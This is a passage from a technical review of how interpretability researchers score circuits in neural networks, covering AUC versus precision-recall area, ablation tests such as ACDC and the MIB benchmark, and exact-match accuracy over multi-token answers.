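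McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common rule that the area under the precision-recall curve is better than the area under the ROC curve (AUC) whenever positives are rare. They prove that swapping a wrongly ordered neighbouring pair raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more if the pair is near the top.

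Each ranking in the example below has three right and three wrong items, so neither class is rare. Average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the precision at each right item.

| Order, highest score first | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right | 0.67 | 0.83 |

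When a model ranks candidate tokens, mistakes near the top matter more because it usually outputs one of its highest-ranked tokens. This is a good reason to report average precision alongside AUC. The reason applies less to ranking examples from two classes, where a mistake in the middle can be just as important. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour subgroups with more positives. In a circuit test, these subgroups could be prompt templates in which positive examples are more common.

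The area under the precision-recall curve has two practical drawbacks. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that estimates of the curve are imprecise when samples are small and one class is much rarer than the other. The area's chance level also varies, because random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of positives.

*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the chance level matters. Its method uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer to a question will contain a factual error, so answers with errors are the positives. The table also includes a second method from the paper's comparison that did little better than chance.

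| Model answering the questions | AUC | Precision-recall area | AUC of the weak method | Precision-recall area of the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.810 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.182 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.550 | 0.463 |

The main method has a higher AUC on Qwen2.5-32B but a much higher precision-recall area on Llama-2-7B. The weak method's results suggest that this gap in precision-recall area is mostly because Llama-2-7B makes more errors, which makes the chance level much higher. Its answers probably contain an error a little under half the time, compared with less than a fifth for Qwen2.5-32B.

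### A six-head circuit for classifying particle jets

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) used AUC to test a circuit in a small transformer for particle physics. The model predicts whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark or from a lighter quark or gluon. The test set had 50,000 simulated jets, half of them from top quarks.

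Rai and Ganguly chose the circuit from sixteen attention heads in four layers. They set each head's output to zero in turn, measured how much the average logit difference on top-quark jets fell, and selected the six heads with the largest effects. For the keep-only test, they zeroed the other ten. They also added the six heads one at a time and tested 200 random sets of six.

| Heads left running | AUC |
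|---|---|
| One selected head | 0.868 |
| Two | 0.892 |
| Three | 0.905 |
| Four | 0.909 |
| Five | 0.947 |
| All six selected heads | 0.953 |
| All sixteen heads | 0.979 |
| Six random heads, average of 200 sets | 0.869 |

The six selected heads scored well, but 8 of the 200 random sets matched or beat them. If that share holds for all 8,008 possible sets of six, about 320 would do at least as well, so the AUC alone is weak evidence that these six heads are special. The random sets' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.125, several scores above 0.93 and others below 0.65. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the model is partly redundant, and that the selected circuit stands out because it combines a high AUC with heads whose roles can be identified.

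They report that the circuit recovers 97.3% of the full model's AUC, but they measure from zero, and chance level is 0.5. Measured from chance, the circuit recovers (0.953 − 0.5)/(0.979 − 0.5), or about 95%, and the average random set recovers 77%.

Even 0.5 may be too low a baseline. Rai and Ganguly trained a simple classifier on the particle embeddings from before any of the sixteen heads had run, and it reached 0.918. The model might therefore do much better than chance with all sixteen heads zeroed. Testing that case would show how much the six heads add.

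AUC also becomes less sensitive as it approaches 1. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and their means differ by d, then

AUC = Φ( d / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A separation of 2σ gives an AUC of 0.92, 3σ gives 0.983 and 4σ gives 0.998. On this assumption, the full jet classifier separates the classes by about 2.9σ and the six-head circuit by about 2.4σ. The circuit then keeps about 82% of the separation, a larger loss than either percentage of AUC suggests.

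The difference between pooled and within-group scores matters here too. Rai and Ganguly divided 10,000 test jets into thirds by mass and calculated AUC within each:

| Jets compared | Full model | Six-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest third | 0.948 | 0.858 |
| Middle third | 0.950 | 0.870 |
| Heaviest third | 0.921 | 0.850 |
| All test jets | 0.979 | 0.953 |

The circuit loses less than 0.03 on the whole test set but between 0.07 and 0.09 within each third. Jets from top quarks tend to be heavier, so the score on the whole test set includes many pairs that mass helps to separate. The circuit seems to separate those pairs well, but it is worse at separating jets of similar mass.

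### Information that the model holds but may not use

The AUC of a circuit comes from the output of an ablated model. Other studies calculate AUC from a head's attention weights or from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. These scores support different claims:

| Source of the score | What a high AUC shows |
|---|---|
| A probe trained on a head's output | the head's output contains the information |
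| A head's attention weights | attention varies with the answer |
| The model's output in a keep-only test | the remaining components can carry the information to the output |

In a knock-out test, a drop in AUC shows that the intact model's ranking depended on the ablated heads.

The jet classifier shows how much these scores can differ. Rai and Ganguly applied the model's final classifier directly to the output of the fourth attention layer and got an AUC of 0.111, which means that about 89% of pairs were in the wrong order. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.977. After the next layer, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.973 and 0.976. Rai and Ganguly conclude that this layer puts information that was already present into a form that the final classifier can use.

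Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported an early example of an AUC based on attention in *Label Words are Anchors*. They gave GPT2-XL and GPT-J a few labelled texts followed by a new text to classify. At the last position, they added up the attention that all the heads in a layer paid to each label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative". They then used AUC to measure how well these totals predicted the label the model chose. In the later layers, the AUC was close to 0.8. They chose AUC partly because attention weights and output probabilities may be on different scales, and partly because a model may choose some labels much more often than others.

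This result shows a correlation between attention and the model's answer, whether or not the answer is right. It doesn't show that the attention produces the answer, and adding up the heads in a layer hides which heads are responsible. The same study tested an earlier stage by blocking attention from the label words to the text before them. Blocking it in the first five layers strongly changed the predictions, while blocking it in the last five had little effect. This supports the claim that label words collect information early, but it doesn't test whether the last position later reads that information from them. Gao and Gao's 2026 keep-only tests of heads at the last position in newer models come closer to testing this second step.

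Guo and colleagues' study shows why probes are poor evidence about individual heads. They trained a probe on every head in several language models to distinguish true statements from false ones, using activations at the last token of the prompt. They then selected one head per layer and averaged the probes' predictions across layers. These are three of the nine combinations of model and dataset they tested:

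| Model and dataset | Best head in each layer | Random head in each layer | Worst head in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TrueFalse | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.917 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval2 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HELM | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.879 |

Random heads were within 0.7 percentage points of the best heads in all nine combinations, and even the worst heads were far above chance. Probes on different heads in the same layer also gave similar predictions, with an average correlation of at least 0.65 in the three models examined.

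One likely reason is that every head in a layer reads from the same residual stream. If the stream already contains a signal that separates true from false statements, many heads will copy some of it along with whatever else they move. Probes on the residual stream did about as well as probes on selected heads on two of the three datasets, and about two percentage points better on the third.

The high AUCs therefore show that a probe can decode truthfulness from many heads. The probes read activations without changing them, so they don't show whether the model uses any of those heads to produce its answers. A researcher could test that by ablating the heads, or replacing their truth signal with the one from a false statement, and checking whether the answers change.

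## Ranking heads against a known circuit

AUC can also evaluate methods for finding circuits. The ranked items are then heads or connections instead of model outputs. For heads, the method gives each one an importance score, and the positives are the heads in a reference circuit that the researcher treats as correct. AUC is the probability that a random head in the reference circuit ranks above a random head outside it. It doesn't test whether the reference circuit performs the task, so a method can get a perfect score by recovering an incorrect circuit.

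### Where the rankings come from

The rankings that take the least compute use attention weights. Researchers use a prefix-matching score to find induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They give the model a random sequence twice, such as "lamp river nine lamp river nine". At the second "lamp", an induction head should attend to the first "river", because "river" followed the first "lamp". The score is the head's average attention weight on such tokens. A selectivity score compares a head's attention to different tokens. For IOI, it could be the attention from the last position to "Mary" minus the attention to "John".

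Attention scores don't measure what a head writes. In GPT-2 small, both the name movers and the negative name movers attend to names, so both can rank near the top even though they have opposite effects on the answer.

Single-head ablation directly measures the effect of ablating each head, for example as the drop in logit difference. It gives low scores to heads whose loss other heads compensate for. Negative heads come last if the ranking starts with the largest drops, but they can come near the top if it uses the absolute size of the change.

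Gradient attribution estimates all these effects at once. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted an earlier method of this kind called HISP (head importance score for pruning). The importance of a component is

I = (1/n) · Σᵢ | (a(xᵢ) − a(xᵢ′)) · ∂F/∂a(xᵢ) |

where a(xᵢ) is the component's output on a clean prompt, a(xᵢ′) its output on the corrupted partner, and F the score of the model's output. The gradient measures how fast F changes as the component's output changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the two outputs estimates the effect of swapping one for the other. The estimate is good only if F changes roughly in a straight line between them.

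### Learned gates

Another approach is to score all the heads together. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the gates to make the correct text more probable. The gates of helpful heads rise and those of harmful heads fall, but the gate of a head with no effect could end up at any value.

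To identify heads with no effect, training continues in two separate runs from the same starting point. One run pushes the gates slightly towards 1 and ends with gates G⁺, while the other pushes them slightly towards 0 and ends with gates G⁻.

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

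The method needs only text for the model to predict, so it also works for long answers and for tasks without paired prompts. However, closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, so a head's score can include damage caused by replacing its output with an unnatural value.

The results also vary between runs. Nam and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each of three tasks on four Llama 3 models, and counted a head as facilitating if its score was at least 0.5.

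| Task | Facilitating in at least one run | Facilitating in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% of heads | 0.7–1.5% |
| Common sense | 57–75% | 3–19% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18–38% |

They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. If so, a run could get a poor AUC just because it found a different sufficient set from the one in the reference circuit.

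They compared the gates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with heads that activation patching had identified on other tasks, but did not calculate AUC against a reference circuit. The heads found by patching had significantly higher facilitation scores on average, based on each head's highest score across 10 or 20 runs. But a difference in averages doesn't show how many other heads score equally high. On the three tasks in the table, at least 68% of this model's heads reached 0.5 in at least one run, so a high maximum may do little to distinguish the heads found by patching from the rest.

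### A high AUC with no correct heads at the top

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, ten of them in the reference circuit, and a method places those ten at ranks 41 to 50. Of the other 990 heads, 40 rank above them and 950 rank below, so the AUC is 950/990, or about 0.96, even though none of the top ten heads is in the circuit.

Precision at k, the share of the top k heads that belong to the reference circuit, shows the problem. The table compares this ranking method with one that puts eight of the circuit's ten heads first and the other two last.

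| Score | Members at ranks 41–50 | Members at ranks 1–8, 999 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Precision at 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Precision at 50 | 20% | 16% |
| Average precision | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The second method is much better for someone who wants a circuit of ten heads. The first may be better for someone who plans to test 50 candidates one by one, because its top 50 heads include all ten members of the circuit. Precision at k can't reach 100% when k exceeds the number of members, so with ten members, precision at 50 can't be higher than 20%.

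Rare positives cause the same problem when a method ranks connections instead of heads. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit for IOI contains 1,041 of the roughly 32,900 connections in GPT-2 small. A method that recovered all 1,041 with a false positive rate of 5% would have an AUC of at least 0.95. It would also include about 1,600 wrong connections, for a precision of only about 39%.

### How ACDC was evaluated

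Conmy and colleagues introduced this way of grading discovery methods in 2023 along with their own method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC works backwards from the model's output:

1. Take a connection and replace its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the connection ablated. Otherwise, restore it.
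4. Continue with the next connection until none are left.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on circuits that earlier researchers had described for indirect object identification (IOI), choosing a later year and completing Python documentation. The paper labelled every connection in each model as inside or outside the known circuit, then ran ACDC with many values of the threshold τ. Each value produced one circuit, whose true and false positive rates gave one point on an ROC curve.

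They did the same for HISP and for subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. The last two columns below show ACDC's results when it used the task's own score (logit difference or probability difference) instead of KL divergence, or zeros instead of signals from corrupted prompts.

| Task | Subnetwork probing | HISP | ACDC | ACDC with the task's own score | ACDC with zeros |
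|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Later year | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

ACDC had the highest AUC on all three tasks in the standard setting, but two of its three scores fell sharply when the settings changed. Conmy and colleagues describe the method as competitive but not robust.

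A method can have an AUC below 0.5 here without favoring the wrong connections. ACDC produces a limited number of circuits, and the curve between them is pessimistic because it keeps the true positive rate flat until the next circuit's false positive rate. A method that returned a single circuit with a quarter of the correct connections and no wrong ones would have an AUC of 0.25.

The later-year task may be a case of this. With the task's own score, ACDC had an AUC of 0.461, but at one threshold it selected 68 connections, all of them in the reference circuit. These were about a quarter of the circuit's 262 connections.

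### Why ACDC missed the negative heads

When ACDC used logit difference, it kept a connection only if ablating it lowered the logit difference by more than a set threshold. Ablating one of the two negative name movers tends to raise the logit difference, so that head's connections tended to fail this test. Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which ACDC recovered these heads using logit difference.

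ACDC can detect the negative heads using KL divergence, but only if their effect exceeds the threshold τ. With τ at 0.0575, it found nine heads, all in the 26-head IOI circuit, but neither of the negative heads. With τ at about 0.004, it kept 443 connections and recovered both negative heads, along with several heads outside the IOI circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

The low AUC with logit difference probably has another cause besides the missing negative heads. Some circuits the methods found had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. These circuits favour the right name in ways that don't reflect how the model normally behaves. HISP did slightly better with logit difference than with KL divergence, at 0.836 compared with 0.789. It ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effect, so a negative head can still rank highly.

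### Errors in hand-made reference circuits

Conmy and colleagues warn that their reference circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. The original researchers had often described classes of heads, so the team had to turn these descriptions into lists of connections. For IOI, they connected every member of one class to every member of the next. For the later-year task, including every connection in the description would have more than doubled the size of the circuit, so they added only some.

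The Python documentation circuit shows how far a reference can be from a working circuit. Its discoverers had suggested which connections mattered but had no software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues did so, the result was poor:

| Circuit | Connections | Average logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
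| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

On average, the reference circuit favours a wrong argument name. The 34-connection circuit closely resembles the reference circuit. The 258-connection circuit matches the model much better, but at least 221 of its connections must be "false", meaning absent from the reference circuit. ACDC's AUC of 0.982 on this task, the highest in its evaluation, therefore measures agreement with a circuit that can't do the task on its own under this ablation.

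A head counted as a false positive can also be a real part of the circuit. ACDC included head 1.0, which was missing from the original list of eight heads, but the circuit's discoverers had later added it to improve performance.

### Matching the reference to the ablation

The right reference circuit can also depend on the ablation method, as it does for the tiny transformer that outputs the share of characters that are "x". Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on that model and on another that reverses a list. Both come from Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into a transformer's weights. With signals from corrupted inputs, ACDC's AUC was 0.679 on the first and 0.200 on the second. With zeros, it was 1.000 on both. (The paper's text says that ACDC had the best AUC on list reversal, but its table gives HISP 0.577 in the corrupted-input setting.)

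Miller and colleagues traced the low scores to the reference circuits, which included the position-only connections that matter under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Methods therefore scored lower for correctly leaving those connections out. When Miller and colleagues limited the reference circuits to connections that matter under resample ablation, ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered the circuits perfectly on both models.

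Two of the methods, subnetwork probing and HISP, changed along with the reference. Both originally scored components, and Conmy and colleagues had included every connection between two important components. This made a perfect ranking of connections impossible in some cases, because two components can both matter even if the connection between them doesn't. Miller and colleagues adapted both methods to score connections directly. The Tracr circuits are also very small, with at most 15 connections in the original references, so perfect recovery there is weak evidence of how well a method would perform on a trained language model.

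### Planted circuits

Researchers can plant a chosen circuit in a model through training, so they know in advance which components belong to it. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, uses this approach. Each model is trained so that swapping activations inside the circuit changes the output as planned, while swapping activations elsewhere has little effect.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model with a planted IOI circuit and used AUC to measure how well discovery methods ranked the model's connections. For ordinary models, they tested the methods using a faithfulness score called CMD, where lower is better and 0 is perfect.

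| Method | AUC on the planted circuit | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution, averaged over blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Gradient attribution with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gradient attribution with paired prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient attribution, averaged over blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
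| Gradient attribution for whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Direct patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Direct patching has the best CMD but the worst AUC. Information flow routes, which measure the similarity between one component's output and another's input without any ablation, have the same AUC as a gradient method whose CMD is far better. The CMD and AUC results are for different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they would lead a researcher to choose different methods. Random scores had an AUC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that small differences in AUC are unreliable here.

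The designers of the planted circuit know which connections belong to it. However, they forced the model to use a tidy circuit during training, and a language model that learned the same task from ordinary text may spread the computation across more components.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly tests rankings without a reference circuit. It tests whether the highest-ranked connections reproduce the full model's behaviour when all other connections take their values from a paired prompt. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

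For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They calculate the normalised recovery score f for each, where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 the full model. Plotting f against circuit size gives a faithfulness curve, and they measure two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit with a share k of the connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. It rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly, even more strongly than the full model does. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. If f were 0.5 over half of the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but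 CMD would be 0.5.

Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would have a CMD of about 0.75, roughly the same as random scores. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the connections but everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015. That is as good as the best results on IOI, even though Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the connections. Researchers therefore need the curve itself to judge small circuits.

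Mueller and colleagues report that Hanna and colleagues' gradient method, which averages over blends of clean and corrupted inputs, had the best average score on both measures. Several other methods came close on CMD. Direct patching did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but had a CMD of 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where the best gradient method had 0.01. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for direct patching because it is slow. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss the combined effect of removing many.

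Circuits made of whole components did poorly, with a CMD between 0.17 and 0.36 on IOI. This is partly because the benchmark measures a circuit's size by counting all the outgoing connections of each included head, so a short list of the right heads can still count as a large circuit. This puts methods that rank only heads at a disadvantage.

Methods that used paired prompts to find circuits also did better than those that used mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses paired prompts. As with the Tracr models, a method benefits when its ablation matches the one used to grade it.

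### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported results for eight new circuit-discovery methods from three teams. One team recalculated the importance scores on resampled sets of prompts and removed connections whose effect kept changing sign. That method's CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four models, level with the best earlier methods or slightly better. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it did worse than Hanna and colleagues' method, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

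Another team averaged the scores of four methods, which raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for Hanna and colleagues' method and 2.30 for direct patching. A CPR of 2.43 means that recovery averaged 243% across circuit sizes, so the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does.

The two measures are not computed on the same circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues' method had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. If both values came from one set of circuits, CMD would be at least 0.85, because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance between the average and 1. The circuits probably differ because CPR uses the connections with the most positive scores, while CMD uses those with the largest absolute scores. Arad and colleagues found "no clear winner" among the new methods, because the best choice depended on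 the measure.

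## Whole-sequence accuracy

Whole-sequence accuracy, or exact match, counts an answer as correct only if every token in it is correct. For N test prompts,

exact match = (1/N) · Σᵢ Πₜ 1[ ŷᵢₜ = yᵢₜ ]

where yᵢₜ is the correct token at position t of answer i and ŷᵢₜ is the token the ablated model predicts there. The product is 1 if all the tokens match and 0 if any of them doesn't.

Fixed wording can't inflate exact match. In the earlier example of the giver and the receiver, the set of heads that got both names wrong has a per-token accuracy of 80% but an exact match of 0%. The set that always got the giver right, and got the receiver right half the time, has a per-token accuracy of 95% and an exact match of 50%.

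### Supplied tokens or the model's own output

Researchers can compute exact match with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens, or they can let the ablated model continue from its own output.

Both methods give the same exact-match score if the model always outputs its most likely token, each prompt has one accepted answer, and the ablation works the same way in both runs. Until the first error, the model receives the same text under either method, so the first error comes at the same position. Later tokens can't change the score because the answer is already wrong.

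The accuracies at individual positions can still differ, because an early error affects later tokens only when the model continues from its own output.

The methods also differ if the model samples its tokens instead of choosing the most likely one. The probability that it writes the whole answer is then

P(y | x) = Πₜ q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the ablated model's probability for the correct token given the correct tokens before it. If every token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 90%, a model that picks the most likely token always writes the right answer, while a model that samples does so only 35% of the time.

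Some ablation methods can be unreliable when the model generates text freely. Using a separate mean for each token position, as in the IOI test, makes sense only if the positions line up across prompts. If an ablated model writes an extra word, every later token shifts out of position.

### How errors at single positions add up

Let aₜ be the accuracy at position t. If errors at different positions are independent, exact match is the product of these accuracies, a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ. Small error rates then add up quickly in long answers:

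| Accuracy at every position | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

The formula requires the accuracy at each position, not the average. The set of heads that always gets the giver right and gets the receiver right half the time has an average accuracy of 95% over the ten tokens. Raising 0.95 to the tenth power gives about 60%, but the set's exact-match accuracy is 50%, because all its errors fall on one token.

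Independence is often a poor assumption, since a difficult prompt can cause errors at several positions. Without it, the position accuracies only limit the range of possible scores:

max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ exact match ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

The upper limit holds because every fully correct answer is also correct at the position with the lowest accuracy. The lower limit holds because position t is wrong in a share 1 − aₜ of answers, and the share of answers with at least one error can't exceed the sum of these shares over all positions. It equals that sum when no answer has more than one error.

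If a model gives 100 answers with four scored positions each, and its accuracy at every position is 0.91, then each position is wrong in nine answers. If the same nine answers contain all the errors, exact match is 0.91. If the errors never overlap, 36 answers contain one, and exact match is 0.64. If the errors are independent, exact match is 0.69. For 20 positions at 0.95, exact match can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, so the position accuracies barely constrain how many complete answers are right, and a researcher has to measure exact match directly.

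### A circuit for two-digit answers

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) test a circuit by checking whether it can write a two-digit answer. They trained three small transformers, each with ten layers of twelve heads, to find a chosen digit of a number in another base. In base 16, for example, 255 has 15 in both the ones place and the sixteens place, so the model should write "15" for either.

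They then searched for the attention routes the model needs. A route is attention from one token position to another in a given layer, so blocking one affects all the heads in that layer. Working backwards from the answer, they blocked one candidate route at a time, starting in the lowest layer and extending the block upwards. They kept a route if blocking it reduced exact match on a validation set by more than two percentage points. The ablated model generated both digits itself during the search and in the final test.

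With only the selected routes open, the models averaged 93.40% exact match on new combinations of number and base, compared with 99.83% for the full models. The circuits kept about 20% of the candidate routes, counting each layer separately.

The result supports the claim that these routes are enough for most of the task when the MLP layers keep running. But the circuits get 6.6% of answers wrong, roughly 39 times the full models' error rate of about 0.17%. Part of the loss could come from the search rule, because omitting several routes together can lower accuracy by more than two points even if omitting each one alone lowers it by less.

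Exact match also doesn't show which digit the circuits get wrong. For the full models, Darade and Thorat report 99.98% accuracy on the first digit and 99.83% on the second. The first digit is easier because it can only be 0, 1 or 2, and is always 0 in bases up to ten. The circuits' errors may therefore fall mostly on the second digit, but their exact match of 93.40% is also compatible with errors on the first.

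Another reason not to multiply the two digits' accuracies is that the two predictions aren't separate computations. The search kept a route from the position that produces the first digit to the position that produces the second, and blocking that route reduced exact match.

Exact match can be high even for a two-token answer when the model lacks the relevant information. When the authors blocked all attention from the answer positions to the token that specifies which digit to report, exact match fell only to 32.06%. Numbers below 1,000 have only a few digits in most bases, so a model can often output the correct one by chance. A circuit's exact-match score therefore needs a measured baseline, just as per-token accuracy does.

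Exact match can also test what a route carries. One experiment replaced the information that the answer positions read from that token with information from another prompt, then compared the output with both prompts' answers. When the prompts differed only in the requested digit, the output matched the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. When they differed only in the number or only in the base, it always matched the original answer. The route therefore passes on which digit to report. The results were harder to interpret when the intervention was limited to a single layer. The output then matched the original answer 25.11% of the time and the other prompt's answer 67.63% of the time. The remaining 7% of outputs matched neither, and exact match doesn't show whether they mixed digits from the two answers or were wrong in some other way.

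### Different circuits for different positions

A set of heads can do well at one position and fail at the next. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found an extreme case in a small transformer that continues sequences of vectors. Each sequence has its own fixed rotation or reflection, which turns each vector into the next. A prompt contains segments of several sequences, each starting with a label. It then repeats one of the labels, and the model has to resume that sequence.

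The team searched for one circuit that predicts the first vector after the repeated label and another that predicts the second. The outputs are continuous, so the scores are squared errors, where lower is better.

| Connections kept | Error on the first output | Error on the second output |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (32,936) | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first output (200) | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second output (40) | 0.32 | 0.02 |

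The circuits share no connections, and each performs poorly on the other's output. A researcher who scored only the first output would accept the 200-connection circuit, even though it can't continue the sequence. Scoring the whole sequence would reveal this failure, and the score should allow some errors instead of requiring an exact match.

Only the label identifies the sequence when the model predicts the first output. For the second, the model can also recognize the sequence from the preceding vector, which the test supplies. When Daniels and colleagues replaced the label with another sequence's, the first prediction became much worse, while later ones hardly changed. They also constructed prompts in which every sequence had the same vector just before the second output. The model could then no longer predict that output well, even though the label still identified the sequence.

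The low error on the second output therefore depends on the supplied vector. Without it, the 40-connection circuit would have to continue from its own first prediction, which is poor.

The evidence for separate circuits is limited. The team searched for them using one arrangement of five sequences, had no separate test set, and used a model from an earlier training run than the one in its other experiments. The label-swapping results come from broader tests and support the same division of labour.

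OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with saved training checkpoints, shows a similar difference between token positions. On English-to-Spanish translation prompts with two examples that labeled the languages only "X" and "Y", accuracy on the second token improved gradually during training. Accuracy on the first token was lower and rose abruptly after about 50,000 steps. Exact match can't exceed first-token accuracy, so it would have stayed low at the earlier checkpoints even though the model could already continue a translation. The gap disappeared when the labels were "English" and "Spanish", which shows that the early checkpoints could begin a translation but failed to infer the task from the examples labeled "X" and "Y".

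### Testing first-token circuits on full answers

Most circuit research avoids these complications by choosing tasks with one-token answers, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. When answers are longer, researchers often score only the first token. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, checked how much this choice matters.

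Their main experiments used the first token of the answer to find circuits for ten tasks in five language models, and then tested each circuit on the other tasks. In one task, the model must output the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The answer is "2 * 5", but the score depended only on the "2". In Qwen3-8B, circuits for subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns and word categories had recovery scores between 0.31 and 0.35 on this task, compared with 0.57 for the task's own circuit. By this measure, circuits for purely linguistic tasks seemed to implement a fair part of an arithmetic task.

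Kisako and colleagues then scored the same circuits on complete answers for four tasks. Their measure isn't exact match but a graded score with supplied tokens:

m = (1/|y|) · Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − (1/|y′|) · Σₜ ln q(y′ₜ | x, y′₁, …, y′ₜ₋₁)

where y is the right answer and y′ the answer to the partner prompt, such as "6 * 2" for "6 * 2 + 5". Each half is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens.

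On the arithmetic parsing task, the three linguistic circuits did worse relative to the task's own circuit when scored on complete answers than on first tokens, so the first-token score had exaggerated the overlap between the tasks. The results hardly changed on calculations written in words, with answers such as "twenty-seven". They were also similar on two tasks that convert expressions between symbols and words, except that the circuit for calculations in words did worse. A first-token score may therefore be misleading on some tasks, and only a test on complete answers shows which ones.

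Averaging log-probabilities across tokens makes this test more lenient than exact match. Suppose a circuit gives the three tokens of "2 * 5" probabilities of 90%, 90% and 1%. The average log-probability corresponds to 20% per token, but the chance of sampling the whole answer is 0.8%. The researchers also reused the circuits they had found using first tokens. A low score on complete answers may therefore mean that a circuit lacks connections needed only for later tokens, and a new search based on whole answers might have included them.

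*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* describes a way to base the search itself on longer answers. The method measures the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' probabilities for whole answers, rather than for one token at a time. This divergence equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over answers the intact model would generate. It includes effects that appear late in an answer, but locating them still requires the divergence at each position.

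### Near misses in string editing

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used exact match on tasks where a wrong answer can share most of its tokens with the right one. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols and looked for a circuit for each. Their circuits consist of individual values in the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, which are smaller units than heads.

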